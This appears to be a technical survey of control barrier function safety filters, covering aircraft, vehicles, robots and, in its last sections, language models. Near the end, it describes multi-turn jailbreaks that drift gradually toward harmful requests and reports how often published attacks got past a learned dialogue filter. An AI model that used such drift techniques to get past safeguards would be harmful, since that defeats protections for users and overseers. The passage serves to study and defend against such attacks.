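A digital controller can impose both limits by restricting how far the action may move from its previous value. In *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) do this for aircraft control surfaces, whose position and speed are both limited. For each surface, the largest permitted increase is the smaller of the room left below its highest position and the distance it can travel in one time step. They calculate the largest decrease in the same way.

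With a single barrier condition, the algorithm tests whether a solution exists by moving each actuator as far as its bounds allow in the direction that raises ḣ. If the condition still fails, no permitted action satisfies it. Otherwise, the algorithm finds the smallest correction by moving all the actuators that affect ḣ together. When one reaches its bound, it stays there and the others supply the rest of the correction. If the proposed action was within the bounds, this takes at most as many passes as there are actuators.

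Autenrieb and colleagues tested their methods on 2,560 random problems, a quarter of which had no solution. One of their algorithms solved every solvable problem and correctly identified the rest as unsolvable. A standard solver failed on seven solvable problems, all close to the limit of what the actuators could deliver. With 32 actuators, the new algorithm took about 0.05 milliseconds, a tenth of the time the standard solvers took. It also distinguishes a failed calculation from a real lack of control authority, which a standard solver can confuse.

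The test applies only to the present moment. Suppose the cart updates its speed ten times a second, with γ = 1 per second and r = 0.5 m/s². At 2 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the barrier condition allows 2 m/s, so the cart passes the test and keeps its speed. At the next update, it is 1.8 m away and must slow to 1.8 m/s, but the lowest speed it can reach is 1.95 m/s. The algorithm correctly reports that no solution exists, but by then the cart is 2.2 m past the last point at which it could have avoided the wall. Autenrieb and colleagues state that their guarantees do not include safety over time, and that they establish Lipschitz continuity only in regions where the same actuators remain at their bounds and at least one useful actuator remains free.

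Their flight simulation shows that the method can work well when the gains and limits happen to be compatible. An aircraft with four control surfaces had to keep its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, below 0.24 radians. The surfaces could move at up to 2 radians per second. The commanded angle was 0.39 radians, and without the filter the angle reached 0.412. With the filter, the angle stayed below the limit at every update, all 2,200 quadratic programs had a solution, and the surfaces stayed within their position and speed limits.

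### Backup manoeuvres and flight tests on an F-16

A controller can calculate the smaller safe set while the machine runs by simulating an escape, instead of using a set derived from formulas. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of such a system, called Guardrails, on a modified F-16 fighter jet. As with the emergency manoeuvres in cruise control, the new margin h_I is the lowest value that the original margin reaches during a simulated *backup manoeuvre*. The controller also checks that the manoeuvre ends in states known to be safe. This kind of margin is called a *backup control barrier function*. The simulated manoeuvre uses only permitted actions, so the actuator limits are built into the margin.

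A conventional filter would also need the gradient of h_I, which is expensive to calculate for a system with many state variables. Guardrails avoids this by blending two commands:

u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh_I),

where β is a positive constant and h_I is at least zero. Far from the limits λ is almost zero and the pilot flies the aircraft. On the boundary λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely.

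Applied to the rate-limited cart, the method satisfies both limits. The backup manoeuvre is to brake at r, so h_I = d − u²/(2r) while the cart moves towards the wall. Let the blended command be the acceleration, and let w_d be the acceleration that the operator wants. If both w_d and the backup command lie between −r and r, so does any blend of them, and the cart obeys the rate limit. The new margin changes at the rate

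ḣ_I = −u(1 − λ)(1 + w_d/r) ≥ −4(1 − e^(−βh_I)),

because u is at most 2 m/s and w_d at most r. The expression 4(1 − e^(−βh)) is a class-K function, so the cart also satisfies a barrier condition. It needs neither a quadratic program nor a search for compatible gains.

In the flight tests, the backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, and the commands were roll rate and *load factor*, the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity. In September 2024, the team ran fourteen test scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Singletary and colleagues believe these were the first flights of a full-size fixed-wing aircraft with a controller based on control barrier functions. A pilot on board had instructions to try to break the limits.

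In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push it through the ceiling and then the floor. It stayed within both limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In another test, the pilot flew at the edge of a closed airspace and then tried for about 25 seconds to roll the aircraft into it. The system turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary and held it there. The final tests combined the airspace boundary, an altitude floor and a load limit, and in one of them the pilot tried repeatedly over ten minutes to break the limits. The aircraft did not cross an altitude or airspace limit in any test.

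The measured load overshot its permitted range of 0.2 to 4 g by fractions of a g, even though the system cut off any command outside that range. Singletary and colleagues explain that they had modelled the response to a command as a simple lag, but the real response is more complicated. They suggest leaving some room between the command limit and the real one, or treating the load as a state with its own safety margin and a better model.

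The blending also caused mild oscillation when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. λ rose and fell, and the aircraft bobbed up and down. A blending function that took more control from the pilot near the limit would have reduced this, but the team prioritized the pilot's authority. The system also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. The guarantee assumes that the aircraft is a point mass, flies without wind and always points in its direction of travel.

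The team aimed for smooth commands but set no numerical limit on how fast a command could change. The blended policy is locally Lipschitz in the aircraft's state, but the pilot's command can jump at any time, and far from the limits the jump passes through almost unchanged. The flights are strong evidence that a barrier method can enforce altitude and airspace limits on a fast aircraft against a determined pilot, but they did not test a barrier condition together with a chosen action-rate limit.

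## What the two limits together still allow

A filter that enforces both limits keeps the margin h from becoming negative and the action from changing faster than r. This guarantee holds for the designer's model of the machine. A real cart can still cross its safety line if it behaves differently from the model or if its controller updates too rarely. Even a cart that satisfies both limits can ruin its load or never reach its goal.

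### Harm that the margin does not measure

Suppose a furnace stands behind the wall, and the cart carries a load that must not warm by more than 40 °C. Let θ be the temperature rise so far. The load does not warm at the starting point, 10 m from the wall, and it warms faster the closer it gets:

ḋ = −u, θ̇ = 0.1(10 − d).

With h = d, the barrier condition contains d and u but not the load temperature θ. The cart in the earlier example satisfies both limits by driving at 0.5 m/s until it is 2.5 m from the wall, and then at 0.2d. But near the wall the load warms by almost 1 °C per second, and it passes its maximum of 40 °C after about 51 seconds. Both limits still hold then, and they would still hold if the load reached 100 °C.

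The designer can repair this with a second margin, 40 − θ. Its rate of change does not contain u, so it has relative degree two and needs the high-order construction. With a first gain of 0.02 per second, the certified states are those with

d ≥ 2 + 0.2θ.

The cart may come within 2 m of the wall while the load is cool, but it has to back away as the load warms. Both margins set upper limits on u, so they don't conflict as long as the cart can reverse fast enough. The designer has to know about the furnace to make this repair, because nothing in the original margin indicates it.

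### Variables that grow because of the filter

In the furnace example the filter merely fails to prevent the harm. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe systems in which the filter causes it. One of their examples has three state variables:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

The margin is h = x₁, and the high-order condition has gains of 2 and 3. The original controller brings all three variables to rest and keeps x₁ positive on the way. The filter still intervenes because x₁ falls faster than the barrier condition allows. In the simulation, x₁ then stays safe, but x₃ grows without limit.

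The cause is visible in the equation for x₃. The high-order condition keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ from becoming negative. Their sum is 3x₁ + x₂, so

ẋ₃ ≥ x₃.

With the filter active, once x₃ is positive, it grows at least 148-fold every five seconds, whatever the controller does. The original controller could bring x₃ down only by letting x₁ fall quickly, which the filter prevents. An action-rate limit would not help, because x₁ and the action both decay smoothly to zero while the filter holds the condition with equality.

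Choi and colleagues use the term *internal state* for the variables that the margin and its derivatives leave out. Control engineers already called a system *minimum phase* if its internal state settles by itself while a controller holds some output at exactly zero. A safety filter only has to keep h from becoming negative, so the slack in the barrier condition remains free and acts on the internal state as an extra non-negative input. Choi and colleagues therefore ask whether some non-negative input can stabilise the internal state. For a linear system with one action, this is possible only if the internal state is stable without any input. When they replace x₃ with −x₃ in the last equation, the internal state is stable and the filtered system comes to rest.

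Non-linear systems leave more slack. In another simulation, a cart balances a pole that must stay within 60 degrees of upright. An ordinary filter keeps the pole within the limit, but the cart drifts away along its track. Choi and colleagues try to stop the drift by using the slack to choose the pole's angle. The cart still drifts with both gains at 2, but stays within a bounded stretch of track with both at 10. Their theorem also requires large enough gains, since the margin has to respond faster than the internal state. A limit on how fast the action may change favours smaller gains, which can conflict with this requirement. The theorem does not cover this conflict because it assumes unlimited actions.

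A second action makes the repair easier. In the three-variable example, Choi and colleagues add an action that directly affects x₃ and a condition in the quadratic program that makes x₃ settle. They do the same for the cart and pole, where the second action is a motor at the joint. Without a filter, the controller meant to hold the pole at 55 degrees would overshoot 60. The ordinary filter prevents this by pushing the cart, which then keeps rolling. Adding a stability condition on the cart's position and speed removes the cart's momentum, and the pole still reaches 55 degrees.

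Sometimes the fault lies in the safe set, and no filter can correct it. Take the system

ẋ = u, ẏ = y + x, with the safe set x ≥ −1.

A positive y decreases only when x < −y. Once y exceeds 1, the safe set excludes every such x, so any controller that keeps the system safe lets y grow without bound. From y = 2, it reaches at least 149 after five seconds. Mestres, Chen and colleagues prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) that every linear system with fewer independent actions than state variables has a safe set with this problem. The designer has to remove the states where this happens from the safe set, which again means including y in the margin.

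The boundary in this example is an infinite straight line, but Mestres and colleagues also consider boundaries of finite extent, such as the edge of an obstacle. They prove that every path from a chosen bounded region of safe states then stays bounded, provided that the controller would reach its goal from anywhere without the filter and that α is linear with a large enough gain.

### Stopping for ever at the boundary

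A filter can also bring a machine to a permanent halt. The robot in the plane has its goal at (3, 5) and must stay 0.5 m from an obstacle at (1, 2). Suppose it reaches (0.72, 1.58), which is on the edge of the safe set and directly behind the obstacle as seen from the goal. The controller's proposed velocity points straight at the goal, and therefore straight at the obstacle. The barrier condition permits no approach on the edge, so the filter removes all of that velocity. The robot stands still with a constant action, and both limits hold.

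A state in which motion stops is an *equilibrium*, and an *undesired equilibrium* is one that the filter introduces away from the goal. Mestres and colleagues characterise these states for controllers k that would reach the goal from anywhere without the filter. For the usual filter, which minimises the ordinary length of its correction, a state is an undesired equilibrium exactly when h = 0 and

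f + gk = −c g gᵀ∇h for some number c > 0.

The left-hand side is the motion that the controller proposes. The right-hand side points exactly opposite to the motion that the filter's correction produces, so the proposed motion and the correction cancel. When the filter intervenes, it satisfies the barrier condition with equality, so ḣ = −α(h). At a standstill ḣ = 0, so α(h) = 0, and h must be 0 because a class-K function is zero only at zero.

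The location and stability of these states don't depend on α, so a designer can't remove the problem by tuning α. At an undesired equilibrium, α only determines how fast the system approaches the boundary. Some programs also include a condition that pushes the system towards its goal, and these programs can stop the system inside the safe set as well as on its boundary.

Whether a robot really gets stuck depends on the shape of the obstacle. On the edge, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle and keeps the part that runs along it, so the robot slides in whichever direction brings it closer to the goal. Behind a round obstacle, the stuck point is the point on the edge farthest from the goal, so any sideways deviation grows. At a proposed speed of 1 m/s, a small deviation from (0.72, 1.58) doubles about every 0.4 seconds, and the robot soon slides past the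 obstacle. Such an equilibrium is called a *saddle* because the system approaches it from some directions and leaves it in others.

A wide, flat wall is worse. If the goal is 1 m behind the middle of a wall 4 m wide, the middle is closer to the goal than the ends are. A robot that reaches the wall near the middle slides to the middle and stays there despite small disturbances.

Mestres and colleagues count these points for systems with two state variables, assuming that each point is either a saddle or stable. Around a single bounded obstacle, the number of points is odd, with one more saddle than stable points. For example, the round obstacle has one saddle, and the flat wall, if its ends are rounded, has a saddle at each end and a stable point in the middle. When the safe set itself is bounded and connected, the number is even, possibly zero, and half of the points are saddles.

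One way to avoid undesired equilibria is to choose the safe set to suit the controller. The margin can be set to h = c − V, where c is a constant and V is a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the goal that always decreases under the original controller. The original controller then already moves the system away from the boundary, so the filter never intervenes and creates no undesired equilibria. This doesn't work for an obstacle in the middle of the robot's space. No continuous controller can avoid a bounded obstacle and also reach the goal from every safe starting point, so at best the undesired equilibria are saddles. Changing the original controller may not help either. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a non-convex unsafe set in which a stable undesired equilibrium exists for every controller that would otherwise reach the goal.

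A system can circle forever instead of stopping, in what is called a *limit cycle*. With two state variables, a linear α with a large enough gain rules this out if the unsafe states form a finite number of connected regions. With three state variables, limit cycles can occur for every α. In an example from Mestres and colleagues, the unfiltered system spirals towards a goal at the origin, and the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). The filtered system can travel round a circle of radius 0.92 on the far side of the ball, once every 6.3 seconds.

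This circle is unlikely to trap a real machine, because it is unstable. A calculation from the same equations shows that a state on the ball's surface slightly nearer the goal than the circle reaches the goal. A state slightly farther away moves to (3, 0, 0), a stable undesired equilibrium, and stays there, so this standstill is a larger practical risk than the circle.

### Disturbances and model error

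All these failures occur even when the model is exact. If it isn't, the margin itself can become negative. Suppose a controller satisfies the linear barrier condition according to its model, but the true rate of change of the margin can be lower than the model predicts by up to ε:

ḣ ≥ −γh − ε.

Let w = h + ε/γ. Since ε/γ is constant, ẇ = ḣ, and the inequality becomes

ẇ ≥ −γ(h + ε/γ) = −γw.

This is the ordinary linear condition for w, so w ≥ w(0)e^(−γt). In terms of h,

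h(t) ≥ −ε/γ + (h(0) + ε/γ)e^(−γt).

If the system starts in the safe set, its margin therefore never falls below −ε/γ. This bound gives the 0.5 m overshoot calculated earlier for a cart with γ = 0.2 per second and a push of 0.1 m/s. If that cart starts at 10 m and always drives as fast as its condition allows, it crosses the safety line after 15.2 seconds.

A larger gain shrinks the overshoot but lets the cart brake later and harder, so the action-rate limit restricts how large the gain can be. With r = 0.5 m/s², the largest compatible gain is 0.25 per second, and the overshoot bound can't be less than 0.4 m. A gain large enough to reduce the bound to 5 cm requires braking at 4 m/s², eight times the limit.

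If the designer knows ε, the filter can require ḣ ≥ −γh + ε in the model, and the true margin then satisfies the ordinary condition. However, the cart then stops 0.5 m short of the line when nothing pushes it.

*Input-to-state safety* deals with disturbances whose size the controller does not know. A system has this property if a disturbance of size at most δ keeps it within a slightly larger set, whose extra width shrinks to zero with δ. Kolathaya and Ames obtain it by adding a term to the barrier condition. Let a = ∇h · g be the action's influence on the margin. An error of size δ in the action can lower ḣ by up to |a|δ, so the added term grows with |a|:

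ḣ ≥ −α(h) + |a|²/κ,

where κ is a positive constant. The disturbance then leaves a true rate of at least −α(h) + |a|²/κ − |a|δ. Completing the square shows that the last two terms together are never less than −κδ²/4. For a linear α, this takes the place of −ε, and the margin never falls below

−κδ²/(4γ).

For the cart, a = −1 and the condition becomes u ≤ γd − 1/κ. With κ = 10 and γ = 0.2, a push of 0.1 m/s no longer takes the cart over the line. A push of 0.2 m/s takes it 0.5 m past the line, compared with 1 m under the ordinary condition.

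*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on a full-size truck without a trailer. The truck followed another vehicle at 16 m/s until that vehicle braked hard. The margin was the distance between them minus a minimum distance that depended on both speeds. An ordinary filter kept the margin positive in simulation but repeatedly let it become negative on the road. The filter's model assumed that the truck could change its acceleration instantly, but the actual acceleration lagged behind the command and differed from it by up to about 4 m/s².

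Alan and colleagues treated the lag as a disturbance with δ = 4.5 m/s² and replaced the constant κ with κ₀e^(λh), which weakens the correction when the margin is large. They tried nine pairs of κ₀ and λ, with three runs each, and five pairs kept the margin positive in every run. The table lists five of the nine pairs. Its last column shows how much the truck's following distance at steady speed exceeded the intended 25 m.

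| κ₀ | λ | Guaranteed lowest margin | Lowest margin in the tests | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 m | 0.8 m | 4.3 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 m | 0.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

With a constant κ the guarantee is almost worthless, since a margin of −40 m would mean a collision. The second and third rows describe nearly identical driving, but the variable κ improves the guarantee from −202.5 to −7 m. The pair with the strongest guarantee was one of those for which the margin became negative, which is consistent with the theory because the guarantee was only that the margin would stay above −3.8 m. The tests are good evidence that the added term helps a real vehicle, but the parameters that worked came from trials of one braking manoeuvre.

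The added term can also require a larger action than the machine can produce. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, give an example with actions limited to between −15 and 15. With the smallest κ₀ they try, about 0.018, the correction at the boundary is about 55. They show that some permitted action satisfies the condition with the added term exactly when κ is at least |a|² divided by the largest slak that any permitted action leaves in the ordinary barrier condition. At the safety line, the cart's largest slack is its reversing speed of 2 m/s, so κ must be at least 0.5. If no permitted action satisfies the ordinary condition in some state, no choice of κ can help. Li and colleagues choose κ₀ and λ before the machine runs, using a linear program over states sampled densely enough to guarantee that a permitted action satisfies the condition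 throughout the safe set.

### Checking the condition only at intervals

Digital controllers add another error because they hold each action until the next update. Suppose a robot must stay inside a round arena with a radius of 5 m, and its controller is set to drive it along the edge at 1 m/s. If the controller could steer continuously, the robot would follow the curve. With ten updates a second, it drives straight for 10 cm at a time, and the first step from the edge ends 1 mm outside the arena.

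Repeated steps make this worse. The straight segments carry the robot outwards at an average of 0.01 m/s, which acts like an error ε in ḣ. With γ = 0.2 per second, the robot settles ε/γ = 5 cm outside the edge. A hundred updates a second would reduce that distance to 5 mm, but no finite update rate would make it zero.

A controller that can predict the next state can instead use the condition from Wabersich and colleagues' tunable filter, which limits the fraction of its value that the margin may lose in one step:

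h(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ)h(k), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Here k counts updates, and γ, which stands for their setting s, is a fraction per step instead of a rate per second. It follows that

h(k) ≥ (1 − γ)ᵏ h(0),

which is never negative if h(0) isn't. The condition keeps the robot inside the arena at every update, and since a straight line between two points in a disc stays in the disc, also between updates.

An obstacle is different, because a straight line between two safe points can pass through it. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a point and moves in a single step from 0.6 m on one side to 0.6 m on the other. The margin is 0.1 m at both updates, so the condition holds for every γ, but the robot drives straight over the point. With steps of 10 cm, the robot can come at most 2.5 mm too close between two safe updates, and halving the step cuts that to about a quarter.

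Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, also point out that discrete-time designs guarantee safety only at the updates. They add that the exact next state of a continuously moving system is usually unknown, so predicting it adds further error. Engineers commonly assume that fast enough sampling keeps violations small, and Bahati and colleagues prove this by treating the held action as a disturbance.

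Let e be the difference between the state at the last update and the present state. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L, the held action differs from the correct one by at most L|e|. If |a| is at most λ, the margin satisfies

ḣ ≥ −α(h) − Lλ|e|.

For a linear α, the −ε/γ bound applies with ε = Lλ|e|. If the state's speed is bounded, frequent updates keep |e| small because the state can't move far between them. By the theorem, a small enough |e| keeps the violation within any positive tolerance, provided the dynamics are Lipschitz and the margin takes small negative values only close to the safe set.

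Smoothness over states helps because a smaller L lets the designer tolerate a larger |e|. The bound can be pessimistic. For a cart that follows u = 0.2d with ten updates a second and a top speed of 2 m/s, the bound allows a violation of 0.2 m, but each step reduces the cart's distance to the line by 2 per cent, so it never crosses.

To remove the violation, Bahati and colleagues modify the sampled action so that it satisfies a stricter barrier condition, with enough margin for the error that builds up before the next update. In the arena, this requires the robot to head slightly inwards. They also analyse controllers that update when a trigger condition is met instead of at fixed times, which makes the method less cautious. In their simulation of adaptive cruise control, the car started exactly on the boundary of the safe set. The ordinary controller violated the limit at every sampling frequency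 they tried, while the modified one kept the car safe even with slow sampling.

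## Barrier conditions on learned controllers and language models

So far, the designer has been able to write the margin as a formula. When the information about danger comes from a camera or a stream of text, designers often train a neural network to estimate the margin, the dynamics or both. The filter then enforces the same barrier condition using these estimates.

### Errors in a learned margin

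Suppose that a learned margin ĥ differs from the true margin h by at most e in every state. A filter that keeps ĥ from becoming negative guarantees only

h ≥ −e.

If the cart's camera overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.3 m, the filter with γ = 0.2 per second allows a speed of 0.2(d + 0.3), where d is the true distance. The cart hits the wall at 0.06 m/s after 17.7 seconds, even though the condition on the estimated distance ĥ holds throughout. Subtracting 0.3 m from ĥ would prevent the crash. This correction requires a bound on the error in every state, but testing a network measures its error only in the states tested.

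The slope of ĥ matters too, because the barrier condition limits how fast ĥ can fall. Suppose the camera's error never exceeds 1 cm but oscillates every 6 mm of track, as in ĥ = d + 0.01 sin(1000d). The slope then varies between −9 and 11 instead of staying at 1. About 5 m from the wall, where the true margin allows 1 m/s, the filter's speed limit falls to 0.09 m/s at the steepest slopes and disappears where the slope is negative.

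In *An Iterative Method to Learn a Linear Control Barrier Function*, Liang and Lo (2022) learn a margin from sampled states. To account for limits on actions, their program fits a set of linear functions and requires that, at each sample, some permitted action satisfies the barrier condition. They use 200 samples for a model of a jet engine. The safety proof also requires the condition to hold between samples, which the program does not check.

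*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) defines the safety margin as a directly computed distance minus a learned correction for the robot's motion. Because the network is built to keep this correction from being negative, the learned safe set excludes every obstacle the robot has detected, however wrong the network is. The set can still be too large if the correction is too small. For example, a cart moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs a correction of 4 m, its stopping distance. If the network supplies 3 m, the set includes a cart 3.5 m from the wall, which cannot stop in time. The paper calls the learned functions "barrier candidates" and reports better collision avoidance than with geometric and hand-designed methods, in simulation and on ground and flying robots.

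### A learned margin in simulated driving

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) measures both the errors of a learned margin and the crashes of a simulated car. The car moves at constant speed past obstacles, and its controller can steer left, steer right or go straight. The true state is the car's position and heading, but the learned controller receives only a written description of the scene. The basic margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge.

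Reinforcement learning on the outcomes of simulated drives trains a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate the lowest value that the basic margin will reach if the car steers as well as possible from then on. This estimated margin is more useful than the basic one. As a safety filter, the model accepts a proposed action if the estimated margin after that action is positive, and otherwise substitutes its own recovery action. The method uses no class-K function, so it does not limit the car's rate of approach until the car reaches the estimated boundary.

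When the learned controller did all the steering, the car crashed or left the road in 18.8 per cent of runs. A controller trained with access to the true state failed in 13.2 per cent. Five general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025, which received instructions but no training for the task, failed in 59 to 77 per cent.

The learned margin classified states as safe or unsafe almost exactly as the better-informed controller did, with an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1 (F1 measures accuracy, counting both misses and false alarms). But the monitor rejected only 56 per cent of the proposed actions that the recovery policy could not make up for. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimates the policy's ability to recover. A high overall score can therefore hide errors in the states where a filter is most needed.

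They also tested a monitor trained only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Pairing it with a good recovery policy did not improve the success rate much, because the monitor detected danger too late for recovery, as in Hobbs and colleagues' example of the car two feet from a wall.

In a second test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a budget of $50 before checkout. The margin is the budget minus the cart's total, so it can be computed exactly. One cart held seven items worth $469.89, and the agent could remove five. An unguarded model improved the margin at every step but left an item costing $101.99 until last and finished $68.98 over budget. The learned controller finished with two items in the cart, worth $40.94 in total. The learned controller and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the unguarded model succeeded with five.

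Pandya and colleagues concede that their method needs a simulator that reliably reports whether an outcome is safe, which many tasks lack. The safety requirement must also be fixed before training.

### Filtering text one token at a time

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, treat text generation as a control problem. A language model writes by repeatedly adding a *token*, a word or part of a word, to the text so far. The state is that text, the action is the next token, and each token is one time step. For the margin they use a separate network that classifies the sentiment of a text:

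h = positive score − the larger of the negative and neutral scores.

The filter is meant to keep the text positive. It applies the discrete-time barrier condition, so each token can reduce the margin by at most a fraction s of its current value. The filter tries candidate tokens in order of probability, removes those that violate the condition, and samples from 30 that remain in proportion to their original probabilities.

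The first experiment used Llama 3 to sample 100 continuations of one opening sentence, each up to 30 tokens long. With s = 1, the filter is a plain blocklist that rejects a token only if it would make the margin negative. The blocklist rejected an average of 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 for s = 0.8 and 162 for s = 0.3. This is likely because the blocklist often let the margin stay close to zero, where more of the possible next tokens would make it negative. All the filtered texts stayed positive.

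Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 50 openings from Reddit, chosen because they began positively and the unfiltered model continued them negatively. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, rated how natural and how positive the results were, from 0 to 1.

| Share of the margin each token must preserve (1 − s) | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness |
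|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 |
| 0 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 |
| 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 |
| 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 |
| 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 |
| 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 |

Every filter made the text more positive, but at values between 0 and 0.8 the decay limit made it hardly more positive than the blocklist alone did. The limit also did not consistently reduce the number of rejected tokens, although it had in the first experiment. The paper recommends intermediate values over a blocklist, but it treats the last row of the table as the blocklist, while its own inequality implies that the blocklist is the second row. If the second row is the blocklist, the table supports the recommendation much less.

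The effect is small partly because each time step is only one token. If each token must preserve at least 80 per cent of the current margin, the condition guarantees only 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, of the original margin after 30 tokens. To guarantee half of the original margin, each token would have to preserve about 97.7 per cent.

When the condition allowed no token to lower the margin, one text turned into a string of cheerful hashtags. The condition held and the classifier's score kept rising, but the text stopped making sense.

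Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge that the classifier was trained on whole texts and may misclassify unfinished ones. The filter can also reject a sentence that begins with a criticism and ends with a compliment. They therefore tested a version that generates three tokens at a time and checks the margin only after the third. With two candidates per step, none of its texts was non-positive, compared with 30 per cent for a method that picks the candidate with the better score. But a rate of zero follows from the filter's design if the same classifier both defines the margin and evaluates the texts.

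### Dialogue and gradual drift

A conversation can move towards harmful content in small steps. Suppose the margin starts at 1 and each turn lowers it by 0.05, while each reply stays close to the last in wording and subject. A limit on how much one reply may differ from the last, like the smoothness penalties in reinforcement learning, does not prevent the margin from reaching zero after 20 turns. The discrete-time barrier condition with s = 0.1 allows a loss of 0.05 only while the margin is at least 0.5, so it forbids the twelfth step, when the margin is 0.45. A plain threshold on the margin would also stop the conversation, but only at the boundary, which leaves no room for error in the margin.

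Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, built a filter for attackers who use this kind of drift. A *jailbreak* is an attempt to make a language model produce content that it should refuse. The state is a list of 768 numbers, which a network updates at every turn to summarise the conversation. The input is the user's query, and one turn is one time step. Another network estimates the probabilities of different safety ratings for the coming reply. With the sign reversed to match the convention used so far, the margin is

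m = probability of the likeliest safe rating − probability of an unsafe rating.

The filter blocks a query unless m exceeds a threshold η. It does not compare m with its value on the previous turn, so it does not limit how fast m decays.

In one example, six turns lead from a harmless subject to a request for harmful instructions. The margins are 0.557, 0.623, 0.001, 0.001, 0.217 and −0.0002. A threshold of zero blocks only the sixth query. A decay limit with s = 0.9 would have blocked the third, because it requires a margin of at least 0.062 there. That block would probably have been a false alarm rather than an early warning, since the language model that judged the replies rated the third one 2 on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe).

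In this example, the subject changed gradually, but the learned margin lost 99.8 per cent of its value in one turn and later recovered. The margin measures a classifier's confidence, which can drop sharply well before the conversation becomes harmful. A decay limit is more useful when the margin shrinks at roughly the rate the danger grows, as distance does for the cart.

Hu and colleagues trained the networks on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo and tested the filter on other models against three published attack methods. On GPT-4o, with η = 0.001, the filter reduced the attacks' success rates from 60 to 3.5 per cent, from 56.5 to 26 per cent and from 72.5 to 32.5 per cent. The score on a test of conversational helpfulness fell from 9.35 to 8.77 out of 10. A filter trained without examples from two of the attack methods still reduced their success rates on Llama 3 from about 40 per cent to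 17.5 and 15 per cent.

The effect of changing the threshold η also suggests that the size of the margin means little. Raising η from 0 to 0.001 cut Llama 3's score on a general-knowledge test from 64.5 to 46.7 per cent. Many harmless questions must therefore have margins between 0 and 0.001, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if the margin is large enough for every reasonable query, at the present turn and the next. Since nobody can list every reasonable query, they assume during training that the attacks include the worst ones. The proof also relies on the learned model of the conversation. The attacks that still succeed are ones these assumptions do not cover. Hu and colleagues concede that the filter may block legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, that its judges and language representations may be biased, and that attackers may find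 ways around it.

### Knowing the state and restoring the margin

The analogy with a vehicle works best for the state of a text. The filter has access to every token so far and can compute exactly what the text will be after any given next token. Text does not change between tokens, so a condition that holds after every token covers the whole text. A dialogue is less predictable because the user chooses the queries. An ordinary CBF requires one suitable action in each state, whereas Hu and colleagues require the margin to hold under every query that a user might plausibly send.

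Other methods act inside the language model. *BarrierSteer* (2026) takes the model's internal activations as the state and learned safety classifiers as the margins, and uses the barrier condition to calculate corrections to the activations. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) surveys a simpler case, in which a language model gives commands to a physical machine. The state is that of the machine, and the language model only proposes actions, which an ordinary safety filter corrects.

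Some theoretical results suggest that an action that restores the margin usually exists. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* models tokens as changing continuously in time and proves that controlling the first token alone makes any function that meets mild assumptions a CBF. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports that a similar result holds for toxicity classifiers, for almost every choice of a language model's weights. A filter that picks ordinary words has less freedom, because it must choose from a finite vocabulary and keep the text coherent.

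In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) object that a barrier condition lets text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold. Their filter keeps a fixed clearance from the threshold and restores it exponentially, and they calculate how large a disturbance the filter can tolerate. Their proof also concerns a continuous-time model and requires conditions on both the network and the classifier. A designer could get a fixed clearance from an ordinary barrier condition by subtracting the clearance from the margin, provided that the reduced margin is still a CBF.

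Unlike a moving cart, a text generator can delete what it has done before anyone sees it, and *RBCBF* combines this rollback with a barrier method. A text generator can also refuse to answer, much as the first cart could stop at once. Pandya and colleagues point out that refusal is not always safe for a system that acts in the world, because a car that receives no steering command keeps moving.

A guardrail has even less influence over a person. In another experiment, the guardrail could only advise a simulated human driver, and its prompt included the correct steering action. Its advice reduced the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent with one who ignored advice that did not sound urgent.

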